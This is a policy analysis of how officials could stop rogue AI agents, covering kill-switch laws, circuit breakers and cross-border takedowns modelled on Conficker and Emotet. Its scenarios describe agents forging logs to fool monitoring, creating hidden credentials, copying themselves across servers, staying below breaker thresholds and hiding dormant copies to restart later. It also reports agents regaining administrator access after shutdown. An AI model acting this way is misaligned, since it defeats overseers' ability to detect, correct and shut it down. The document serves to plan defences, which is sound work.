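Their main finding is that neither federal nor state officials could cut a rogue AI's electricity quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where it was running. Serving a model to users takes far less computing power than training it, so a rogue system could be in one of many small, inconspicuous sites. Even if officials found the site, cutting its grid power might achieve little, because in two recent events data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. It is also unclear which officials could lawfully order a shutdown and who would have to carry it out.

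If a system obviously threatened civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles to shutting it down. The law matters more in a less extreme emergency, where a moderately dangerous system that its developer can't turn off is running on hardware that people can identify. Even then, cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can move to new machines faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

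The finding applies only to forcing electricity off from outside, which Colgan and colleagues consider a weak last resort. A data centre operator who wants to help can turn off the right machines without involving the power company. If private firms refuse, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to compel a shutdown.

### An agent in a leased data centre

The paper illustrates this with an agent that a mid-sized firm uses for commercial hacking. The firm licensed a closed frontier model, trained it further, and runs it on leased data-centre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extorting payments that it calls consulting fees.

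The first rung fails because the agent gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The second fails because the agent has been creating extra credentials under the firm's account, and nobody has a complete list of them. The third fails because the developer's licence controls what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to turn off the firm's agent.

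At this point the Secretary of Homeland Security might try to use the Kill Switch Act. But the firm is probably too small to be covered, and the data centre is not covered if it only rents out space and power. The developer probably is covered, but it does not control the machines, so unlike the other two, it could not carry out an order.

The July FRONTIER Act might do slightly better. It applied to anyone who had trained a frontier model, so a court would have to decide whether the firm became a frontier developer by further training someone else's model. The Kill Switch Act could also help if the Secretary required developers to keep a working off-switch in every copy they license. Some customers would object, because they pay for private copies so that no one else can interfere with them.

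The simplest solution is to persuade the firm, which is not on the agent's side and can ask the data centre to turn off the machines it leases. One of the hospitals could call and show that the attacks come from those machines. If the firm believed its own logs instead, the hospital would have to take its evidence to a court, which could order the operator to act. Cutting the building's grid supply would be the worst choice, since generators might keep the agent running, and if they failed, every other customer in the building would go offline too.

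A stronger AI might have noticed that the logs were false, but the remaining difficulty is getting one building operator to turn off the right machines, which doesn't require a more capable AI. This example is also easier than it could have been, because all the machines are in one place. If the agent had also copied itself onto the hospitals' computers, the authorities would have had to stop those copies as well as turn off the leased machines.

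### Finding out whose agents they are

The RAND Corporation ran an exercise to find out how senior American officials might handle an attack by rogue AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on security. They faced a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents and had to diagnose it, debate the options and recommend a response.

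They kept returning to who was responsible. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether the attacker was China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. A government can threaten China with retaliation, but threatening a rogue agent is pointless. If the agents turned out to be rogue, retaliating against China could start a war while the attack continued. China might also be the country whose help they most needed, to shut down copies of the agents on its territory.

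Many participants thought the United States lacked the means to respond. If a rogue AI was behind the attack, they thought, it had spread so widely that an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted faster technical analysis, infrastructure that could withstand attacks, and a detailed plan written before any crisis. An exercise cannot prove that a real government would behave this way, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread. But in July, Hugging Face also had trouble determining who or what was behind an attack.

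China has at least part of such a plan on paper. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers AI security. A Chinese official who learns of a runaway AI can therefore use the existing system for other disasters, and would probably meet less legal resistance from a company than an American official would. That may save time once someone has found the AI, but the official still has to locate its copies, and a company has fewer ways to challenge a mistaken order.

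### False alarms and misuse

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier warn that lawmakers want kill switches but have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, which worries some people. Stan (2026) points out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the sitting administration would make the decision. A president could threaten an AI company that had criticised the government, and the threat alone might be enough. The Secretary would also decide whether an incident had happened and hear the first appeal, which would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

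The triggers are broad too. The last one in the bill requires only that a covered system pursued an unintended goal, even if it caused no harm, although the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the power as one for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. Today's models pursue unintended goals fairly often in small ways, so a coding model that cheats on its own tests could qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, which should protect the company from a full shutdown over something so minor, but the Secretary would also be the first judge of what is proportionate.

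Honest mistakes may be more common than abuse. Suppose officials review 1,000 suspicious incidents a year, of which five are real emergencies. Their test catches all five and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 995, or about 20. If they ordered a shutdown for every flagged incident, about 80 per cent of the orders would be mistakes. The figures are invented, but any test for a rare event has this problem unless it is extremely accurate.

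A mistaken shutdown could also do damage. The two models that Anthropic switched off in June had been available for three days, so few businesses can have depended on them. Turning off a model that hospitals had used for a year could do far more harm. A hacker who gained control of the switch could cause the same outage on purpose. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the bill, goes further and argues that the switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

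The July FRONTIER Act had better protections. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state what the company must do to get it lifted. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have the burden of proof, and could then go to court. The act would also have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though a president could presumably still have used export law and cited other reasons, as in June.

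These protections mostly apply after the order, so they cause little delay, whereas Anthropic's draft requires going to court first. Acting first makes more sense against something that spreads, because a judge can restore a wrongly suspended service but can't recall copies that escaped during the hearing. Acting first is also much easier to defend if the first order is mild. Slowing a model for an hour would give officials time to check whether the emergency was real, and doing so by mistake would cause far less harm than a mistaken 45-day suspension.

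Even an hour's slowdown requires someone to notice the problem, reach the Secretary and consult two other senior officials.

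## Can automatic circuit breakers halt a cascade before anyone decides?

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. Nobody has to notice the problem or reach the Secretary, because people made the decision in advance and a computer carries it out. Stock exchanges have used breakers since 1988 and are a good test of the idea, because narrow automated systems have long reacted to one another there at high speed.

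### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, wrote the official account, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program therefore sold more when trading volume rose, even if its own selling had caused the rise.

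High-speed traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, but together they never held more than about 6,000. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45 the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent. By 2:45:28, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

At that second, an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago exchange where all E-minis trade, halted trading in them for five seconds. The safeguard trips when a chain of automatic orders would move the price too far at once. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it does every day, and prices steadied and began to recover. The pause's exact effect is uncertain because we can't know what would have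 happened without it.

CME's pause would have stopped any program, however capable, because a trade cannot happen unless the exchange matches it. CME therefore did not need a more capable program than the one that was selling. This is evidence against premise 3, at least when one operator controls the only place where the harmful action can happen.

The pause covered only futures, though. Some individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The stock market's own circuit breaker did not trigger. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the American exchanges and several trading firms, explains that it required a fall of 10 per cent. Even a fall that large would not have triggered it, because the rules allowed no halt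 at that level after 2:30 p.m.

### Finding the right threshold

The exchanges had introduced their breakers after the Dow fell 22.6 per cent in one day in October 1987. The first thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall, so the thresholds drifted much as a fixed compute cap does. The exchanges raised them, but not by enough. When the breakers first tripped, in October 1997, the market was down only about 4.5 per cent, and a second trip less than an hour later closed it for the day. The exchanges then switched to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, which were too high to trip in the 2010 crash.

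The present thresholds date from 2012. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, explains that trading halts for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent, though neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Single stocks have their own limits, which prevent trades too far above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

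The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges' computers stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities. CME was not connected to the signal, so its staff listened to a conference call and halted the related futures by hand. Although the system was well rehearsed, its only manual step came about a minute late, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during those delays.

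The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Price swings eased after each one, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The group was assessing its own members' rules, so its conclusion calls for some caution. The index also fell further after every halt. A short pause was enough in 2010, when the trouble was a burst of selling that would soon pass, but it could not remove the cause of the falls in 2020. A breaker would have the same limitation against rogue agents if they still had their task when the pause ended.

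### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide breaker on 1 January 2016 and withdrew it a week later. A move of 5 per cent in the main index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7 per cent closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of trading, the index hit the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. It hit the second less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, so the market was open for about a minute between them. Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016) quotes a spokesman for the regulator: "The negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect."

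The usual explanation is the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt hurry to sell while they still can, and their selling pushes the price to the threshold. Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested this with second-by-second data on Chinese futures in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index fell towards a threshold, though ordinary volatility did not rise. Demand to trade also increased, but the supply of orders to trade against did not. In a comparison period without the breaker, distance to the same level made no significant difference.

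That is fairly good evidence, but it comes from only four days, and it conflicts with studies of other markets. The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent in 2020, and it had no data on falls near 20 per cent.

The spacing of the thresholds may explain the difference. In China only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closed market, so a trader who had just sat through the first halt had good reason to fear the second. The American gap is 13 points. A breaker for AI agents should probably copy the American design, with a mild first step and a wide gap before the last.

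### Breakers for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers for an AI agent marketplace separated from the open internet by gateways. Monitors would track three signals rather than a price: how quickly transactions between agents were increasing, whether one group was taking an abnormal share of the resources, and how fast agents were creating new tools. Rapid tool creation might be an early sign of patchwork AGI.

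The response would come in tiers. At first the marketplace might charge more for each transaction or limit how often particular agents could use a service. It could also apply these measures to a whole section of the market. The strongest response would be to pause all non-essential activity across the entire market. For emergencies, Tomašev and colleagues also suggest disabling the most dangerous functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

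It is difficult to decide which systems are "non-essential". In the grain scenario, the freight system delivers food, so it would probably count as essential and keep running through a pause meant to stop it. If it did not count, the pause would halt deliveries to mills already short of grain. A stock exchange can close for an afternoon without disrupting the food supply, but for systems that move physical goods, slowing them down or returning some decisions to people is usually safer than stopping them.

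A stock exchange reopens after a fixed time, but in this proposal full operation resumes only after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. That is sensible if the agents might otherwise resume the behavior that triggered the halt, but it also means that a false alarm restricts operation until the investigation ends. The agents also need safe ways to resume. For example, an agent that stopped halfway through a payment has to find out whether the money went through before it tries again.

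All this requires knowing which agent is which. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent an identifier that nobody can forge, list it in a central register and tie it to a legally identified owner. Any agent it created would be tied to the same owner. Without such a register, an agent that a breaker had stopped could return under a new name. But whoever controlled the register and the breakers would have a lot of power, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of both.

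### Stopping work that an agent has passed on

Suppose the breaker stops the coding agent in the grain scenario after it has asked a second agent to rent servers and a third to copy the ordering software onto them. The other two agents would keep working. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the marketplace to track every task an agent has started or delegated, so that overseers can interrupt them all.

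*VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing agents' permissions, describes two ways withdrawal can go wrong. In the first, agents A and B both give work to C, which passes some of it to D. If A loses its authority over C, C should still be able to work for B, but a system that cancels everything downstream stops both C and D. In the second, D belongs to another company and the first company's system can't detect it, so D continues with a job that nobody authorises any more.

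Even a perfect list of agents may not be enough to halt a cascade. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that cancelling every agent below the first one can miss a message, a reservation or a nearly finished transaction that has already left the group. Its protocol handles these separately, by letting them finish, blocking them or moving them to an authority that is still valid.

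*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a shutdown procedure that includes steps for when shutdown fails. The system stops new work, cancels or contains work in progress, and reports any downstream agents it cannot reach. If this takes longer than a time limit declared in advance, people take over. The report of unreachable agents may be the most useful part, because an operator who thinks everything has stopped will not keep looking for agents that are still running. In July, OpenAI's later agents used material left behind by stopped agents to regain administrator access.

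Agents that all run on one model can also fail together without passing any work to each other. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that dividing agents into separate groups can limit how far trouble spreads between them, but does not remove the risk that comes from the shared model. To address that risk, someone has to prevent the fault or reduce the agents' shared dependence on the model. If a bad update affected a thousand agents at once, a breaker that blocked messages between them would achieve little. It would have to suspend the model, which may be easier because a single company often controls it.

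### How high should the threshold be?

In an invented example, a marketplace hosts 100 groups of agents. Each group normally sends 1,000 messages a minute, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100. A breaker slows any group that sends more than 1,300 in a minute.

If the traffic follows a bell curve, a healthy group exceeds 1,300 in about 0.135 per cent of minutes. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the marketplace should expect

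100 × 1,440 × 0.00135 ≈ 194 false alarms a day.

Staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. If the marketplace raises the threshold to 1,500, the same calculation gives one false alarm every 24 days. Real traffic has more extreme bursts than a bell curve predicts, so false alarms would be more frequent than that.

The higher threshold still catches a runaway loop. If a group's extra traffic starts at 100 messages a minute and doubles every minute, its total rises from 1,100 to 1,200, 1,400 and then 1,800, and the breaker trips in the fourth minute.

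A patient group is different. If it adds a steady 100 messages a minute, its total averages 1,100, which looks like a slightly busy day. It could still send 70,000 extra messages, about as many as the July agents exchanged in six days, in

70,000 / 100 = 700 minutes,

or just under 12 hours, with only about a 2 per cent chance of tripping the breaker. A second breaker could count messages over a whole day or week and notice the 10 per cent increase, but a business that had just gained some customers would look the same. Breakers are good at stopping things that speed up, and much worse at noticing a group that never hurries.

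Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to learn to stay just below any fixed threshold, so they recommend triggers that are hidden and keep changing. This might also weaken the magnet effect, since an agent cannot easily rush to beat a hidden limit. But honest firms could not plan around the rule, and would find it hard to tell whether the operator had applied it fairly. American exchanges, by contrast, publish their trigger levels every morning. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a tiny charge on every interaction, which has no threshold to stay below, though honest firms would have to pay it too.

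### A bank run among AI agents

Most 2026 work on interrupting groups of agents consists of designs, but one experiment shows how early an intervention may have to come. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had 15 AI depositors share a simulated bank for 12 rounds, each choosing every round whether to stay or withdraw. The bank was sound if enough of them stayed, but each withdrawal could force it to sell assets at a loss, which gave the others more reason to leave.

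The bank failed in 77 per cent of the runs, and it failed every time with four of the seven models tested. No agent had instructions to cause trouble. The experimenters had chosen conditions in which the bank could go either way, so the figure is a poor guide to how often real banks would fail. But the runs show that agents acting cautiously on their own behalf can together set off a cascade, as the traders in China may have done.

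Fu and colleagues tested voluntary commitments, enforced by the simulation, rather than a halt. When depositors could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell to 26 per cent. Paying depositors to stay helped less. In the simulations that avoided failure, many agents had committed before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. A breaker that waits for clear evidence of a run could easily trip too late, since money already withdrawn does not come back when the bank reopens.

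### What markets have and agents lack

| What a breaker needs | American financial markets | AI agents on the open internet |
|---|---|---|
| A known venue | All E-minis trade on one platform, and the stock exchanges share a halt signal | Agents run on many clouds, websites and private machines |
| Identified participants | Regulators can trace each futures trade to an account | No common register of agents and owners |
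| One rule-maker | The SEC approves common rules for the stock exchanges | No central authority, as Reid and colleagues point out |
| A measurable price | The S&P 500, updated every second | No agreed measure of trouble |

A single company can supply the first three for its own agents. OpenAI had all three in July, and what it needed to measure was very simple. Its agents were supposed to work alone, so the normal number of messages between them was zero. If OpenAI had been counting messages, almost any threshold would have tripped a breaker on the main message board's first night, two days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Breakers work best where the harmful activity should not be happening at all, because false alarms are few and a patient group has little room to stay below the threshold.

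The open internet has no such baseline. The grain loop at least runs through a price, so an exchange could stop the fund from buying by pausing trading in grain contracts. But the freight system would keep filling its warehouses, and the approval step would still be missing when trading resumed.

Outside a marketplace, a breaker would probably have to work through datacentres. Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that controls at that level, such as kill switches for chips, faced no technological hurdles. They gave software that would monitor or restrict particular AI tasks their lowest readiness rating, meaning that it lacked even a working prototype. The bluntest response, shutting down chips, is therefore available before the milder ones that would make a false alarm tolerable.

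Automatic circuit breakers also need many companies to agree on what to measure and to act on the same signal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that no single party can put in place the measures needed to deal with failures that build up across many organisations' agents. American stock exchanges took 24 years, two crashes and a false alarm to arrive at their present thresholds, even though they monitored only one number.

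## Can many authorities with partial powers act together in time?

Premise 4 is that nothing else, including cooperation, makes up for the lack of a stronger AI. In federated governance, several authorities share oversight under common rules, and each has power only over its own part. None could stop a rogue group that spans several countries alone, but together they might.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying arrangements like this, which she called polycentric. In the 1970s her team compared police forces across American metropolitan areas. Small and medium-sized departments usually patrolled better than large ones, but crime laboratories and radio services worked better when there were only a few. Similarly, a cloud company knows its own customers better than a ministry does, but working out which model a rogue agent runs on is probably a job for a few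 good laboratories.

Having many authorities also provides redundancy. If five of them are watching for trouble and each has an even chance of noticing it, at least one will notice with probability

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97.

Stopping a rogue group is harder, because it may be able to keep operating if even one country does nothing. In her later work on climate change, Ostrom warned of leakage, in which an activity that one place restricts moves to another. AI agents could move in minutes rather than the years a factory takes.

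### How Conficker took its orders

The closest precedent for a rogue group of this kind is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows. On 20 November sensors at the research institute SRI were detecting about 3,000 infected computers an hour, mostly from older malware. The next day the Conficker worm began infecting computers without the fix, and by nine that morning the sensors were detecting 115,000 an hour. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, tells the story through interviews with 15 of the people who fought the worm.

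Millions of infected computers are of little use to a criminal who cannot send them instructions. Earlier botnets, or networks of hijacked computers, got their instructions from a few dozen fixed web addresses, which defenders had learned to block. The Conficker worm instead calculated 250 new domain names each day, and every infected machine tried them every three hours. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names and leave instructions there. The machines accepted only instructions with the author's cryptographic signature, so nobody else could register a name and use it to make the worm delete itself.

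The machines coordinated through a shared signal. At first they did not need to exchange messages, because they could all calculate where to look for it.

Researchers soon worked out the calculation too, so they could list every name the worm would try in the coming weeks. If they registered them all first, the author would have nowhere to leave instructions.

### Blocking 50,000 names a day

A small security firm, Support Intelligence, began by registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense. This soon became unsustainable, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system. On 3 February 2009, ICANN's managers met researchers, the FBI and the registries (companies) that run .com, .org and other large domains, and divided up the work. The researchers would calculate the names, the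 registries would block them, and ICANN would waive its fees and contact registries abroad.

The group worried about getting help from China, whose .cn domain was on the worm's list. The Chinese registry agreed to help as soon as a public holiday ended, and some analysts say it even took over names that other people already owned.

On 12 February the Conficker Working Group announced itself to the press. Four days later a new version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without contacting a domain name. Within weeks came another version, which would generate 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April. The names would be spread across more than 100 top-level domains, most of them belonging to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to get those countries to help.

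SecurityWeek reports that national registries generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and that local laws sometimes got in the way. Some registries refused to block domain names without a court order. Piscitello notes that even one day's delay could undermine the response, because the worm used a new list of names every day. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority cooperated.

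The author had chosen a good countermeasure, because blocking requires near perfection. Suppose the group blocks each name with 99.99 per cent reliability. Its chance of getting through a day without missing any of 250 names is

0.9999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.975,

but with 50,000 names it is

0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007.

Each missed name would do less damage than before, though. A machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so one missed name would reach about 1 per cent of those machines that day.

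In March, when the group was still dealing with the shorter list, it failed to register two or three names, and the author used them to upgrade more machines. Nearly a million computers eventually moved to the new version. On 1 April the group blocked every name, and nothing happened. A week later the author got around the blocks by passing an update directly from machine to machine, and used it to install a spam program and fake antivirus software.

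### What the group achieved

The members thought their main achievement was keeping the author from controlling most of the botnet. Blocking worked on the older versions of the worm, which had infected far more machines, because those versions could not pass updates directly. Nobody ever used those millions of machines for a large attack.

It is hard to know how much credit the group deserves. The Rendon Group interviewed only that group's members, and suggests that the author may not have been trying very hard. The publicity may also have scared the author off.

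One member of the group called the effort to clean up infected computers an "absolute failure". A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million machines still carried its early versions. The group could block domain names centrally, but only the owners could repair their computers, and many did not know their machines were infected. Nobody had publicly identified the worm's author.

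Most of the group were volunteers with other jobs, and many burned out. Its mailing list grew to at least 300 people, and some members feared that the worm's author was reading it. Governments helped very little. One member described the American contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", although the US government funded some of the research on the worm's code.

The group also had no clear legal authority to take websites offline. It blocked a few legitimate ones by mistake but restored them quickly after their owners complained.

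### How police took over Emotet

The campaign against Emotet, another botnet, depended on legal powers that the Conficker group lacked. Emotet spread through infected email attachments, and its operators sold access to the victims' computers to other criminals. In January 2021 authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine seized control of several hundred servers that ran it (Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021)). The authorities had been investigating for two years, according to DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021).

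The police then used the botnet's own update system against it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that officers abroad replaced the malware on servers in their countries with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers, and the FBI notified authorities in more than 50 countries about other compromised machines. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that a further update on 25 April, which reached roughly a million computers, made the malware uninstall itself.

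Emotet still came back that November. The police file had not removed other malware from the victims' computers, and one of these programs, TrickBot, began reinstalling Emotet on machines it had infected (The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021)). But the new botnet was small at first, so the police had at least held Emotet back for ten months.

| | Conficker | Emotet |
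|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Companies, researchers and domain registries | Police and prosecutors in several countries |
| What they controlled | The names where the worm looked for orders | The servers that gave the orders |
| What they relied on | Goodwill, and knowing the names in advance | Legal powers, secrecy and two years of preparation |
| How it ended | Most machines cut off but still infected | About a million machines cleaned, but a return within ten months |

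Police cooperation of this kind continued in March 2026, when the United States, Germany and Canada took down the infrastructure of four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices, as Reuters' *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide* (2026) reports.

Both cases count against premise 4, because people stopped or contained a group of systems that no single authority could have reached. But neither group of systems adapted by itself, since an infected computer followed its instructions until a person wrote new ones. Conficker's author took 38 days to produce the second version and four days to respond to the group's announcement. AI agents might find a new meeting place within minutes. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages again within a day of restarting in July.

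Capable AI agents are easier to find than worms, which can run unnoticed on an old office computer. The agents need a lot of memory and processing power, usually on expensive chips that somebody owns and pays for, at least until good models run on ordinary home computers. A coalition that enforced a cap like the one in the 2025 draft agreement would already know where most of these expensive chips were.

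### What exists for AI

The closest thing to a standing international body is a network of national AI safety and security institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members, which include Britain's AI Security Institute, compare ways of testing models. They can therefore detect a dangerous model, ideally before release, but they do not monitor the agents that later run on it. The network cannot decide on a shutdown or carry one out.

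On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

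The signatories support rapid alert systems and want companies and governments to share information about serious cyber and AI control incidents. These measures could have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face, both now signatories, work out sooner whose agents were behind the July attack.

So the Paris Call may eventually improve detection, but it gives nobody the power to decide for the group. The signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That would cover OpenAI's agents in July, but not copies of an open-weight model on somebody else's servers. The call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

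Two weeks later, Al Jazeera reported, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. A framework that included the United States and China could fill the largest gap in the Paris Call. For now it is only a request, so no one can yet use it to detect a rogue system, decide on a response or carry one out.

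*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) contains the most detailed plan for an emergency. It separates accidents, such as feedback loops between systems, from incidents in which an AI deliberately resists. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers at the facility, national and global levels. The global ones would require governments to negotiate in advance how to shut down systems in several countries at once. For an AI that resists, it recommends escalating measures, from isolating particular systems to cutting off power. Officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

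The paper also distinguishes containing a rogue AI from removing it. If officials restore the network while copies survive, they face the same problem again. In its example, an AI hides pieces of itself on home devices, along with a small program that follows the news and restarts the AI when the authorities relax. The Emotet malware returned in a simpler way after police had apparently eliminated it.

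The framework can help officials decide what to do and who should authorise it, but nobody has adopted it. It also deliberately leaves out detection, verification and geopolitics, which may be the hardest parts of handling a crisis that crosses borders.

| Arrangement | Can it detect? | Can it decide? | Can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Dangerous abilities, through testing | No | No |
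| Paris Call | Perhaps, once alert systems exist | No | Only each developer, on models it controls |
| UN framework | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* | Outside its scope | It offers guidance | No |

Supporters of caps recognise this gap. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI on demand. They list how governments should respond to an AI emergency among the questions that still need research.

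### Who would do what

A workable arrangement would let each participant take mild steps immediately and require approval for anything drastic.

| Who | At once | Only with approval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Suspend suspicious accounts and tell others how to recognise the model | Withdraw the model from all customers |
| Cloud providers | Freeze suspicious machines for 24 hours without deleting anything | Extend the freeze or wipe the machines |
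| Network operators | Block addresses on a shared list for 24 hours | Disconnect a whole data centre |
| Regulators | Check alerts and ask other countries for a freeze | Compel a company that refuses, where national law allows it |
| States | Honour one another's 24-hour freezes | Cut off power or cross-border networks |

Cloud providers would need legal protection for freezes made in good faith, or they would hesitate. A freeze could still do harm, so hospitals and similar customers would need a way to get one lifted within minutes. Requests for a freeze would have to include technical evidence, since otherwise a government could use the system to silence a newspaper in another country.

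During the Conficker response, ICANN found that its contact details for some registries were wrong or led to someone without the authority to act. This suggests that each country would need an official on duty day and night who could approve a freeze. The Rendon Group recommends employing two or three people to keep track of the details, which volunteers with full-time jobs had struggled to do. Separate teams could analyse the agents, contact providers and clean up, provided they kept one another informed.

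### Three countries, hour by hour

In this invented example, a coding agent built on a permitted open-weight model has a standing task to keep a service running, and it has been copying itself onto servers it rents with stolen payment details. At hour 0 there are 300 copies in country A, 200 in country B and 100 in country C. The copies double every six hours wherever nobody stops them. The model's developer cannot switch them off because they run on other companies' machines.

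| Hour | With an arrangement agreed in advance | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cloud company in A notices the stolen payment details and alerts officials on duty in all three countries | The same company freezes the copies in A and emails a general address in B |
| 3 | The developer identifies the model, and providers in B and C find more copies | The copies in B and C notice the loss and move to new accounts |
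| 6 | All three countries freeze the copies at the same moment. There are now 1,200, and the freeze misses 60 | Nobody in B has read the email |
| 12 | The 60 have become 120. A second sweep catches 108 of them, which leaves 12 | An official in B asks A for proof |
| 24 | The 12 have become 48, and a third sweep leaves about 5. A judge in C approves a longer freeze | B freezes 3,200 copies |
| 48 | After two more sweeps, about one copy is left | A court in C orders a shutdown. There are 25,600 copies in C |

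The last figure comes from

100 × 2^(48/6) = 25,600,

and assumes that the group can find enough computing power to keep growing. Most of the damage comes from the country that started with the fewest copies, because it was the slowest to act.

The later sweeps matter as much as the first freeze. In twelve hours the surviving copies multiply by four, so if sweeps come every twelve hours and each catches a share p of the copies, the group shrinks only if

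4 × (1 − p) < 1,

which means that p has to be above 75 per cent. The example assumes 90. Cloud companies might manage that on their own servers, but the Conficker group came nowhere near it on other people's computers.

In the version with an agreement, the company in A waits five hours after noticing the copies before it freezes them. The wait allows the copies to double in number, but a freeze in A alone would have warned the copies in the other two countries. The police who took down Emotet waited much longer for the same reason. If the copies were attacking hospitals, A would have to act alone and accept that the rest might scatter.

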